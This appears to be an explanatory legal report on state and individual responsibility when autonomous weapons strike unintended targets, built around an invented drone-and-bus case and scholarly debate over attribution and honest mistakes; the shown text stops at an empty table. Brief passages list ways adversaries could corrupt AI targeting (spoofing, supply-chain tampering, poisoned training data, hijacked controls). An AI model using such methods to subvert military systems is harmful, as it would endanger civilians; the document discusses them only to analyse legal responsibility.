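# Legal responsibility for unintended acts of a state's autonomous systems

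## What the law asks when a machine attacks the wrong target

Under international law, it can be unclear who is responsible when a state's autonomous weapon or software does harm that nobody in command ordered or wanted. The question arises because some weapons now select their own targets. Some drones circle until their sensors detect something that fits a stored description, then dive at it. Some missile batteries fire at an incoming object before a person could react. When such a machine hits an airliner or a bus, no individual has decided to attack it. No treaty deals with autonomous weapons as a class, so lawyers apply older, more general rules and disagree about how far those rules reach.

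### Autonomous systems and unintended engagements

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. A common starting point is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. A system still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has picked.

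A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but tanks of a given model do not. So a weapon that flies out to destroy whatever radar vehicles it finds is autonomous, even though a person chose the type of target, the place and the time.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, uses nearly the same definition and explains its legal importance. The weapon carries a profile of its targets and attacks when its sensors detect a match in its surroundings, so the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. This uncertainty is part of the design and causes most of the legal problems.

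The American wording may be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that fell in early September, and ordered a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2023 definition excludes programs that only recommend targets to a human operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that runs the targeting process should count as a weapon system in its own right. Human review of a program's recommendations can be brief. Israeli operators in Gaza reportedly approved AI-generated targets after 20 seconds on average, according to Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

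The directive also excludes cyber capabilities. That exclusion makes little sense for questions of responsibility, because an attack program that spreads through networks and selects which computers to disable raises the same problem as a drone. "Autonomous system" therefore has to cover any weapon or program that, once activated, selects and acts on targets without further human action, whether or not the military had it built.

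The Pentagon defines an unintended engagement as any use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including damage to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Its directive requires "acceptable levels" of risk, consistent with completing the mission. The glossary states that the goal is not the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach only by never firing. Some unintended engagements will therefore happen even when everyone has followed the policy.

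### How these systems go wrong

The simplest cause of an attack on the wrong target is a flawed model. Target-recognition software learns from examples, such as thousands of images that people have labelled "radar vehicle" or "other", and training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. If the labels are wrong or the examples are unbalanced, the model learns the wrong rule. Suppose nearly every long vehicle with a box on its roof in the training images was a radar vehicle, and hardly any of the images showed buses. The model may then classify a bus with a rooftop air-conditioning unit as a radar vehicle every time. This kind of error is present before the weapon leaves the factory, so good testing can catch it there.

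Testing is much less help when a weapon meets conditions unlike those it was trained for. The model may be sound and the tests honestly run, but the weapon may have been tested in a desert in summer and then used in a town under snow. Engineers call such inputs "out of distribution". Conditions can also change gradually over months, as an enemy repaints its vehicles or changes how it moves them. The Pentagon's answer is to monitor the environment and test again when changes matter, which works only if somebody notices the change in time. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), the Geneva law professor Paola Gaeta cites the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines which learn by interacting with their surroundings must make mistakes along the way, and that neither their makers nor their users can foresee all of them.

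Enemies can also cause the failure on purpose. The Pentagon's list of causes includes cyber-attacks, tampering in the industrial supply chain, jamming, decoys and spoofing, which means feeding a sensor false signals. An enemy that can make a drone mistake its position can choose where it ends up. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote in a letter about the directive's revision that an accident with an American weapon could lead a host country to withdraw basing or overflight rights, giving an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating systems that the Pentagon fielded in haste. Such interference complicates legal responsibility, because the state that launched the weapon can argue that someone else aimed it.

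In the last case, every system works as its designers wanted. One state's patrol drone might be instructed to jam any radar that locks on to it, while the air-defence battery across the border is instructed to treat jamming as the start of an attack. The battery's radar locks on, the drone jams it, the battery fires, and other drones in the patrol respond to the shot. Neither state could have found the problem by testing its own equipment, because each keeps its instructions secret from the other. It is arguable whether this engagement is "unintended", since both commanders approved the instructions but neither wanted the exchange of fire. No source gives a measured rate for such spirals between military systems, so this case rests on reasoning about how the instructions would interact.

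Unlike human error, a software flaw is repeated in every copy of the program. Gaeta cites a 2016 report by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who judged the chance of failure low but the possible damage very high, because a whole fleet could fail in the same way at the same time. If 100 drones each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking a wrong target, and their errors are independent, the fleet will make one wrong attack on average, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. If the errors instead come from a shared flaw, triggered in every drone by a condition that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the average is still one wrong attack, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

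Because copies of a system share its flaws, the first wrong attack gives the state reason to suspect every other copy. A second strike from the same cause is then much harder to describe as an unforeseeable accident.

### An invented case

Suppose State A is at war with State C. A commander in State A launches a group of loitering drones to hunt State C's radar vehicles inside a fixed area. These munitions circle over an area and dive on a target when they find one. One drone misreads its data, leaves the area and crosses into neutral State B, where it classifies a bus as a radar vehicle and destroys it, killing the passengers. The commander followed procedure, and the drone had passed its tests. At first nobody knows why it misread the data.

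The weapon is an ordinary one for the purpose. As Gaeta notes, armies first used loitering munitions against radars, for a limited time and in areas chosen beforehand, and only later against a wider range of targets, including people. Although the drone left the perimeter State A had set, the state's precautions were close to what diplomats now ask for. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter reports that in April 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons proposed a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate and control, mission settings that the system cannot significantly alter, a way to switch it off in time, and a defined perimeter.

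### The bodies of law

In international law, primary rules set out what states and people must not do, and secondary rules determine who is responsible for a breach and how they must answer for it. Much confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish them. For example, "the drone broke the law" and "State A is responsible" are separate claims that need separate arguments.

The law on the use of force is a body of primary rules. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force against another only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. State B will complain that an armed drone entered its territory and blew up a bus. State A will reply that it never meant to use force against State B, and lawyers dispute whether that lack of intent matters.

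The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, governs how states may fight during a war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions to limit that harm. Warring states must also keep their operations out of neutral territory. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully only if people can reliably foresee its effects, limit its operation as the law requires, and trace what it did back to those responsible. They also describe an unresolved disagreement over whether the law allows any mix of humans and machines as long as the effects are lawful, or requires a human being to make certain judgements personally.

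Perimeters matter a good deal here. Gaeta quotes the lawyer William Boothby's point that even a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians is not unlawful by nature if its users keep it to places and times where no civilians are present. State A's drone was much better at telling them apart, but the case for launching it still rested partly on the fixed area, and that part held only while the drone stayed inside.

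Due diligence is a duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm to other states. A state breaches it by not trying hard enough, so harm alone does not prove a breach. The standard example of a breach is a state that knows hackers are attacking a neighbour from its territory and does nothing. In the bus case, State B would ask about State A's testing, its safeguards against spoofing, and how quickly it reacted when the drone strayed.

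The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, codified the secondary rules of state responsibility in 2001 in the ILC Articles. A state is responsible when conduct counts as its act and breaches one of its international obligations. Whether the conduct counts as the state's act is a question of law, called legal attribution. Tracing is the separate factual work of finding out whose drone it was and why it turned. A responsible state must stop the breach and repair the harm. The ILC Articles do not generally require that the state meant harm or was careless, so whether fault matters depends on which primary rule State B invokes.

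Individuals can be prosecuted for war crimes, which are serious violations of the law of armed conflict. A prosecutor must prove a criminal act and a mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the crime requires. The commander in State A would be hard to convict, because the commander wanted to destroy radar vehicles and had no reason to expect a bus. Gaeta argues that programmers are even harder to prosecute, because a war crime must be linked to a particular war and they usually do their work in peacetime, with no link to the war in which the weapon later fails. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

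State responsibility does not depend on individual guilt. State A may owe State B compensation even if every soldier involved is innocent, and convicting the commander would not change what State A owes. The International Court of Justice decides disputes only between states, while the International Criminal Court tries only individuals. Many writers who speak of a responsibility gap mean a gap in individual guilt, because the mental element of a crime is missing when a machine does something nobody expected.

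The main answers to "who answers?" are these:

- The state, for whatever its weapons do. Gaeta holds this view, and considers it beyond question that the conduct of a state's autonomous weapons is the state's own act, even when the user did not intend the result.
- The state, but only if it was careless. Lawyers take this position if they treat the relevant duty as one of effort, or if they think an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts excuses a state.
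- The company or the programmer who built the system. Marta Bo, whose work Gaeta discusses, argues that programmers could be liable for war crimes if they could foresee the risk.
- The operator and the chain of command. The Pentagon takes this line in a statement that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes, which places responsibility with people and not "within the software itself".
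- Nobody, in at least some cases. Mako holds that present law leaves such a gap and wants binding international rules to close it, although the same article treats command responsibility both as a doctrine that fails for autonomous weapons and as one that could narrow the gap.

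## The view that a state answers for whatever its weapons do

The simplest answer to the bus case is that State A is responsible for the explosion because its army launched the drone. Lawyers who hold this view treat an autonomous weapon like an artillery shell that lands in the wrong village. They ask whose forces fired it and do not think it matters that the weapon picked the target. The view rests on the ILC Articles and two treaty provisions about armies at war.

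### From a soldier's act to a state's act

Under Article 2 of the ILC Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The two conditions are independent. An army that sinks an enemy warship in a lawful battle has acted for its state but breached no obligation. In its commentary on the Articles, which Gaeta quotes, the ILC warned that attribution alone does not determine whether conduct was lawful.

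Article 4 covers most military cases. The conduct of any state organ counts as the state's act, whatever the organ's function or rank, and "organ" includes any person or entity with that status under the state's own law. Armed forces are the standard example, so a private who presses a launch button acts for the state as fully as the defence minister does. Francine Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026), applies the article to the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armies, treating their use of AI in combat as the conduct of their states.

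Article 5 adds people and bodies outside the official structure whom the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that guards prisoners. Their conduct counts as the state's while they act in that capacity.

Under Article 7, an organ's conduct remains the state's act even when the organ exceeds its authority or breaks its instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity. Every army has orders against killing civilians, so if breaking those orders made a killing a private act, a government could escape responsibility for any massacre by producing its rulebook, and the victims' state would have no means of checking what the real orders were. A soldier on patrol who shoots a prisoner against orders is still acting in an official capacity, while a soldier on leave who stabs a rival in a bar is acting privately.

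In war the rule is stricter. Under Article 3 of Hague Convention IV of 1907, a warring state is "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that updated the Geneva Conventions, repeats this almost word for word. The United States never joined the Protocol but is a party to the Hague Convention. Neither provision mentions official capacity, and some commentators conclude that a state at war answers even for what its soldiers do as private persons. Gaeta cites the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven's explanation that soldiers at war are more likely than other officials to end up in situations where nobody can tell whether they are acting for the state. A soldier who loots a house while searching it for weapons would be an example. Article 55 of the ILC's articles leaves room for the stricter rule by letting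 special rules displace the general ones.

A state answers for a soldier who deliberately defies orders, so it would be strange if it escaped responsibility for a drone that merely made an error. But all of these rules are about people, which weakens the argument. The Hague and Geneva provisions cover acts by "persons", and Article 7 concerns an organ that exceeds its authority. In the bus case the commander acted within authority, and it is not clear that the drone, which went beyond its instructions, is an organ.

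### Boutin's doubt

Bérénice Boutin, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, gives the fullest statement of this difficulty in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. She starts from the ILC's wording. A state cannot act by itself, so the drafters referred throughout to human beings, individuals, agents and representatives. Where they mentioned groups, corporations or entities, they meant bodies made up of people. Boutin concludes that a state cannot be responsible for harm that does not originate in something a person did or failed to do.

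Boutin's second step is that attribution also requires the human conduct to have caused the breach or helped to cause it. With a rifle, this requirement goes unnoticed because it is obvious who fired. With an autonomous system, the operator may have had no real influence on the outcome. She therefore looks for some other person whose conduct can connect the harm to the state, and sorts military AI into four situations.

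- An operator has genuine control. For example, object-recognition software serves as a vision aid while the operator also sees the scene directly. The operator's act is the state's act under Article 4.
- A system runs by itself once someone activates it, as an air-defence battery does in automatic mode. The operator may be able to abort an attack, but has so little time and information that Boutin gives this power no weight. The conduct that counts is the decision of the commanders or politicians who deployed the system and set the limits within which it could fire.
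- Software proposes targets and a person approves them. If the operator can really assess a proposal, the approval is the state's act. If speed and volume reduce approval to a formality, attribution runs through the officials who adopted the software, because they were in a position to examine its risks beforehand.
- A future machine is so independent, perhaps even sentient, that it evolves and behaves beyond human control. Here Boutin thinks the link to any human act could be too weak to support attribution.

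She suggests an analogy between this imagined machine and the people Article 8 covers. These people are not state organs but act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, such as an armed band that a government directs. Article 7 might then cover the occasions when the machine exceeded its instructions.

Boutin is uneasy about her own solution because it requires lawyers to treat a machine as an independent agent, which lends support to the idea that AI systems could have moral agency or legal personality. She would rather make sure that people keep their role. Rohit Gupta, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), writes that Boutin absolves the state when a fully autonomous system goes beyond its mandate. That overstates her doubt, because she looks for a way to hold the state responsible even then and concludes that military AI creates no gap in state responsibility.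 However, the relevant human conduct may be that of the people who decided to use the system rather than that of its operator.

### Gaeta's reply

Gaeta rejects the causal step altogether, partly on grounds of consistency. Boutin accepts that the decision to deploy the automatic battery is close enough to the harm. Gaeta sees no reason why the same decision should be too remote when the machine is more advanced, since in both cases a person chose to use the system and the system produced the result. And if cause is defined loosely enough to cover every decision to deploy, the requirement no longer excludes anything.

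Gaeta's other argument comes from the drafting history. The Italian lawyer Roberto Ago, whose reports to the ILC are the source of the attribution rules, described attribution as a "normative" operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. He reasoned that a state is a legal person with no body, so no physical act is its own until a legal rule makes it so. The ILC adopted this approach, and its 2001 commentary bases attribution on criteria set by international law, "not on the mere recognition of a link of factual causality".

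On this account, a state acts through people, and what they do while carrying out its functions is its conduct. Soldiers who launch an autonomous weapon in a military operation are carrying out one of those functions. Gaeta holds that this is enough to attribute any unintended engagement during the attack to the state, whatever went wrong inside the weapon.

Gaeta also points out that the rules on prohibited attacks, such as the ban on attacking civilians, bind the warring parties directly and are not addressed to a particular person at the controls. They therefore apply whichever weapon a party uses. By contrast, the law of the sea obliges states to require the master of a ship to rescue people in distress, and lawyers now debate whether that duty applies at all to a ship with no master on board.

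Gaeta has the stronger argument on the history. Boutin offers the causal link as something that "can be argued" and does not take it from the ILC's text, and the commentary weighs against it. Gupta, writing on Verfassungsblog, also insists on human conduct but calls Boutin's reliance on causality a fundamental error. Causation can still matter when a particular obligation forbids causing a certain kind of damage, because a claimant must then prove the cause to prove the breach.

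Gaeta and Boutin also disagree less than their exchange suggests. Gaeta describes Boutin's hard case as any intelligent weapon that operates with no possibility of human intervention, but Boutin reserves it for speculative future machines. In her scheme, a drone that flies beyond radio contact and picks its own targets belongs with the air-defence battery, and the decision to launch it is enough to make the state responsible for what it does. So both reach the same result for weapons that exist today.

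The disagreement still matters in practice, because if attribution depended on cause, a state could contest every case by arguing that the software, the weather or the enemy contributed more to the outcome than its own officers did. Gaeta worries that a state would describe an unlawful attack as the work of software that nobody can explain, and therefore not its own. Armies already disclose little about how they choose targets, and the opacity of machine learning would add to that secrecy.

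Gaeta's position is harder to apply when nobody decides to launch the weapon. Ago too wrote that only what individuals or groups do, or fail to do, can be attributed to a state, and Gaeta finds the necessary human act in the launch. If a software fault made an armed drone take off from its depot without anyone ordering a mission, the state's responsibility would have to rest on earlier conduct, such as arming the drone, storing it without a physical lock, or buying it without proper tests. Boutin argues that developing or buying a military system is itself an act of the state and can itself breach an obligation. But State B would then be complaining about poor storage or testing, and would need a rule that governs those things. Gaeta concedes that causation is a real challenge for failures to act.

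### Treating the machine as an agent of the state

Another way to deal with the absence of a human actor is to treat the machine itself as an organ or agent of the state, which would make its conduct the state's conduct. In 2013 A. Guarino, a contributor to a NATO-sponsored conference on cyber conflict, proposed recognising autonomous attack programs as state agents. Gaeta reports Guarino's suggestion that the programs could carry mandatory signatures or watermarks in their code to show whether they were civilian or military.

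Magdalena Pacholska gives the most careful version of this view in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Israel Law Review, 2022). Pacholska does not think that present weapons need it, and uses an invented case to show why. An army base in a war zone has an automatic defence system that flags anyone who carries a weapon, comes within a set distance and ignores warnings. One night, villagers carrying machetes run towards the base to escape enemy fighters, and do not respond to the warning lights and loudspeakers.

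In one version of the scenario, the commander asks human sentries to check, and orders the shooting after they confirm that the group looks hostile. In the other, the system fires by itself with no separate confirmation. Pacholska finds a breach in the second version, because the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The breach is the state's because the commander who chose to use such a system is an organ of the state. No proof of guilt or of a causal chain is necessary.

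Pacholska objects that if the state's responsibility always depends on a wrongful decision by the commander, the commander may face disciplinary or criminal proceedings. That seems unfair if the weapon had passed its legal review, was very hard to understand, and malfunctioned in the kind of situation it was tested for. Pacholska proposes reading Article 4 as covering "organs or agents" and counting the machine as an agent, but only if it can change its own operating rules beyond a set framework. Nobody has fielded such a machine.

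Support for this reading comes partly from the ILC's commentaries, which often use the phrase "organs or agents", although the word "agent" does not appear in the articles themselves. It also comes from a 1949 case about injuries to United Nations staff, in which the International Court of Justice defined an agent in the widest terms, as anyone through whom the organisation acts. Pacholska sees nothing in that definition that would exclude an object. The proposal covers only state responsibility, and would not make the machine a legal person or a moral agent.

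Pacholska acknowledges that this is a suggestion for what the law should become. It fails as an account of present law because, as Gupta points out, organs, entities and groups in the ILC Articles all refer to the human beings behind the conduct. The Court's definition does not help much either, since it refers to "any person". Gupta makes the same objection to the trade lawyer Jaemin Lee, who argues that "organ" and "entity" could already include an AI system to which a state has delegated authority. Gupta argues that showing that no rule forbids this reading does not supply a legal basis for it.

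Gaeta identifies a further defect in Boutin's Article 8 analogy. Article 7, the rule on exceeding instructions, applies to organs and to those with governmental authority, but not to people whose conduct is attributable only because the state directed or controlled them. If a machine were classed with them, its conduct would be hardest to attribute to the state when it strayed from its mission, which is when attribution is needed. Pacholska's version avoids this problem by starting from Article 4.

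The fairness argument is also weaker than it looks, because on Gaeta's account the launch is the state's act whether or not the commander was at fault. A court can therefore find the state responsible without blaming the commander. The proposal would make a difference in the depot case, where nobody launched anything. Its drawback is that a state that accepts its drone as an agent also accepts that the drone, not the army, carried out the attack.

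### What states have said together

Governments have endorsed a series of texts about responsibility, most of them from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The group's 2022 report, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states that every internationally wrongful act of a state entails that state's responsibility, including acts that involve these weapons. This rules out the argument that autonomous weapons fall outside the law of state responsibility, but otherwise repeats the first of the ILC Articles. The statement applies once a wrongful act exists, and does not specify when a machine's error amounts to one.

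A second theme is that responsibility stays with people and states. The expert group included the idea in its guiding principles of 2019, and the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI says that responsibility can never pass to machines. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the expert group had provisionally agreed by 18 December 2025, gives a fuller version. It says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" under the law, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States would also have to investigate incidents that may involve violations. The draft was subject to the usual condition that nothing was agreed until everything was.

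This text supports the view that a state always answers for what its weapons do, though less fully than it first appears to. It makes states responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems). That clearly covers a decision to launch, but nobody decided to strike the bus. A government could therefore accept the whole draft and still maintain that it answers for a careless launch but not for a careful one that went wrong. However, under another paragraph of the draft, the law of armed conflict binds states, parties and individuals, "not machines", so a government cannot treat the strike as a breach by the drone alone.

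The delegations are not divided over the principle itself. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the day before the September 2026 session closed, records delegates discussing a later draft. Peru counted the draft's recognition that accountability cannot pass to machines among the major achievements. Others regretted the loss of a paragraph on not manufacturing or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and Norway called the space for agreement "razor-thin".

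The United States accepts that accountability stays with people but rejects new rules to secure it. In the March 2026 session, its delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, *Human Responsibility Retained*, Lieber Institute, 2026). The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that no single standard fits every weapon and mission, and that commanders, operators and those who design or approve a system remain accountable. Many delegations found the new phrase too weak to protect civilians, according to the peace organisation WILPF. Russia also thinks existing law is enough, while other states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

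The American position is about which people within a military are responsible. It does not address when the United States itself would owe something to another state. The proposed wording could still affect that question, because good faith and care are standards of effort. If the law judged attacks by those standards, a state whose officers had been honest and careful could say that it had met its obligation, even if the attack had killed a bus full of passengers.

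### State A and the bus

In the invented case, the attack is clearly State A's act under Article 4, because the commander belongs to its armed forces and launched the drones as part of a military operation. The drone's leaving its area does not change this, just as wind drift would not change it for a shell. State B does not need to show that anyone exceeded their authority, so it does not need Article 7 or the stricter wartime rule. Boutin's test gives the same answer, because State A's decision to deploy the drones contributed to the deaths even though the limits it set did not hold.

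Enemy interference complicates this only in extreme cases. If State C sent false position signals and the drone flew off course, the attack is still the one State A launched, and Gaeta's formula covers it. If State C's hackers took over the controls and steered the drone into the bus, they were directing the attack, and it is hard to say that the drone was still performing a function of State A. State B's complaint against State A would then be that State A failed to secure its weapon.

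In the ordinary version, State B has met one of the two conditions in Article 2. It must still show that State A broke a rule, and the lawyers who agree about attribution disagree on this point. Gaeta holds that an attack on civilians is a breach even if it results from an honest and reasonable mistake. Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that such an attack is not a breach. Force majeure, which excuses a state for events beyond its control, is a separate defence, and Gaeta doubts that State A could meet its conditions.

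Pacholska's reasoning raises another problem for State B. In the story of the villagers, the wrongful conduct was the commander's choice to use a machine that fired without a check. State A's commander sent a tested drone into a fixed area and followed procedure. If that choice was lawful, the act is attributable entirely to State A, but it may not be wrongful.

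## The view that a state answers only if it was careless

Whether State A breached an obligation when its drone hit the bus depends on whether the rule State B invokes allows for honest error.

Some rules are obligations of result, which a state breaches if it fails to achieve or avoid a particular outcome, however hard it tried. Others are obligations of means, which require only a proper effort. Gaeta and Bo explain the distinction in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on autonomous weapons and war crimes. A courier who loses a parcel has broken the contract, while a surgeon whose patient dies after competent treatment usually has not.

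Where a breach depends on a state's effort, lawyers also have to decide how poor that effort must be. A negligent state takes less care than a reasonable state would. A reckless state knowingly runs a serious risk without good reason. Under a strict standard, this difference is irrelevant because the wrong outcome is itself the breach.

A mistake of fact is an honest but wrong belief about the facts, such as taking an airliner for a fighter jet. On the view that a state answers only if it was careless, such a mistake is not a breach when a sensible officer with the same information could have made it.

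### Self-defence against an attack that never came

In January 2020, days after Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic asked on the blog EJIL: Talk! how the law treats force used because of a mistaken belief. His examples included an officer who mistakes an airliner for an American cruise missile, and a state that goes to war because faulty intelligence has convinced it that an attack is under way or about to begin.

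Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this wording makes the right depend on what happened, not on what a government believed, so a state that fires at an imaginary attacker has used force unlawfully. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), a law review essay on the Tehran case, recommends a strict rule of this kind. Such a rule is attractive because the state that made the error bears the consequences. It also removes an easy excuse, since a government that starts a war on bad intelligence can nearly always claim to have been sincere.

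Governments have not clearly accepted this reading. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be responsible if it had mistakenly believed an attack was under way, and several other governments seemed to agree. Milanovic tentatively concludes that the law might excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, but only in on-the-spot defensive reactions. The need to act would have to be "instant, overwhelming", a phrase from American diplomatic correspondence about the destruction of the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. This excuse would cover a ship's captain with seconds to decide about an approaching aircraft, but not a government with weeks to check its intelligence before an invasion.

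The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert restatement of international law for cyber operations, has a similar test, under which the state's judgement must have been reasonable on the information available at the time. The practical argument for such a test is that an officer who waits for certainty about an incoming missile may wait too long, and that soldiers cannot follow a rule that requires them never to be wrong.

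The exception is hard to apply to autonomous systems. A mistake of fact is a mistaken belief, and when a machine fires at a harmless ship, there may be no person who believed anything about that ship. Lawyers can treat the machine's classification as if it were an officer's belief, or they can examine what the people who deployed the machine believed about how it would behave. The second approach is sounder, because software cannot be honest or dishonest. But it weakens the excuse, because Milanovic justifies leniency by the lack of time, and although the machine reacts in a second, its designers and buyers had years to decide how it should react.

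State A cannot use this exception in the bus case, because nobody in State A thought that State B was attacking. Even if State A's lack of intent meant that it had not used force against State B, State B could rely on Hague Convention V of 1907, which declares neutral territory inviolable with no stated exception for accidents.

### Civilians attacked in error

State B's other main complaint is that State A attacked civilians. The law of armed conflict prohibits making civilians the object of an attack, and Gaeta and Bo read this ban as an obligation of result. Its wording does not allow for mistakes, though it has express exceptions, such as for civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. The law separately accepts some incidental civilian harm from an attack on a military target. Gaeta and Bo argue that, apart from such exceptions, lawyers should interpret the ban broadly because its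 purpose is to protect the victims of war. They add that the ILC Articles do not include "error" among the circumstances that excuse a wrongful act.

Other scholars on this side point to a difference in drafting. Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker acted wilfully in its definition of grave breaches but not in its ordinary ban, which suggests that the drafters deliberately left intent out of the ban.

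Abhimanyu Jain, a contributor to the same journal issue, disagrees with its editors and argues from international practice that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the ban. Some lawyers reach the same result from the text, because to "direct" an attack at civilians seems to imply knowing that they are civilians. Pacholska finds modest support for this position in a few decisions and official statements:

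- In 2005 the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. It found no breach, because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct.
- In 2017 the High Court in London, reviewing British arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described the principle of distinction as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians.
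- Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken official positions that read intent into the rule, and Pacholska knows of no clear practice the other way.

Pacholska also relies on the maxim that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and on the "Rendulic rule", which requires courts to judge commanders on what they knew at the time. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general. An American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared him of one charge, over the devastation of northern Norway, because he had believed that Soviet troops were close behind him.

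The decisions carry less weight than this list suggests. The claims commission, which was dealing with damage from shelling, called both indiscriminate and deliberate attacks unlawful, so it did not make intent a condition of every breach. The British court was reviewing export licences, and its remark was arguably unnecessary to its decision. Gaeta and Bo have the better case on the text alone. But states make international law partly through what they accept as law, and there is little sign that they accept that a careful army breaks the law whenever it makes a mistake.

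Both sides agree that a careless misidentification is unlawful, because the law separately requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. In Pacholska's story of the villagers with machetes, the army asked its sentries to check, and it met this duty if it could feasibly have done no more. It makes no legal difference whether the false information came from the sentries or from software. Human rights law contains a comparable duty. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of flight MH17, although whoever fired had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. The court recalled in *Ioppa and Others v. Ukraine* (2026) that Russia had taken no measures to reduce the danger to civil aircraft.

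The two readings of the ban lead to different results only where an army took every feasible precaution and still struck civilians, but the choice between them affects what State B must prove in every case. Under a strict rule, State B has to show only that the drone hit a bus. If fault matters, it also needs evidence of what State A's officers and engineers knew, which State A will want to keep secret. Gaeta quotes the jurist James Crawford, who oversaw the completion of the ILC Articles, on the constant difficulty of proving wrongful intent or negligence. Supporters of reasonable care can answer by proposing to reverse the burden of proof, so that State A has to show that it took care.

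### When the same mistake keeps happening

*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) found that errors in the American air campaigns of the past two decades followed a pattern, whereas the idea of an honest mistake suggests a single event. Oona Hathaway is a law professor at Yale, and Azmat Khan is an investigative reporter who obtained the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. Errors were far more common than officials had acknowledged. Some strikes hit people whom analysts had misidentified, some killed civilians nobody had detected, and some set off secondary explosions. Investigators often relied on inadequate video and incomplete strike logs, and units sometimes investigated themselves, so the same kinds of error continued.

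Hathaway and Khan conclude that calling a strike a mistake does not settle whether it was lawful. Several international courts have treated recklessness as enough for a war crime, although their decisions are inconsistent. By that standard, some strikes that governments have dismissed as mistakes could be crimes. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that these courts have made recklessness sufficient in general.

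Their argument about states does not depend on that dispute. Hathaway and Khan hold that the law makes states responsible for preventing certain mistakes, and that a state should have to correct a system that keeps producing them. They expect this to save more lives than prosecuting more individuals, because punishing one analyst leaves a faulty procedure in place. In a footnote, they ask whether a state would have a duty to detect and repair its AI system's mistakes, though they do not try to settle the law on AI. On their reasoning it would, so after an attack on a second bus, State B could complain about both the attack and State A's failure to correct the software.

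### Three accidents at sea

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House legal adviser, applied the competing standards to three hypothetical accidents. Each involves armed underwater drones that stay at sea indefinitely and fire without a human decision.

In one accident, drones that have passed their owner's standard tests wrongly conclude that two foreign warships passing lawfully through the owner's coastal waters are about to attack, and sink both. In another, a rival state corrupts the drones' training data (data poisoning). The drones then mistake a third state's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers, for a naval vessel and fire on it and on a naval operations centre ashore. The last is an escalation like the one between the patrol drone and the air-defence battery. Two states' drones meet just outside one state's coastal waters. That state's drones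 fire warning shots when their sonar is jammed, and the other state's drones sink the ones that fired.

Deeks thinks governments are most likely to accept a standard of good faith and objective reasonableness, both for self-defence and for attacks in war. Because starting a conflict by mistake can do so much harm, Deeks also wants extra checks before a state deploys such a system, including a very high level of confidence in its performance, friendly hackers who try to break into it, and trials against a rival AI. If governments think reasonableness doesn't require these checks, Deeks suggests that they adopt a higher standard, "abundance of caution", that does. The table gives the results under the law on the use of force. Deeks states the strict result for the warships, and the other entries in that column apply the same rule.

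| Accident | Strict standard | Reasonable care | Abundance of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
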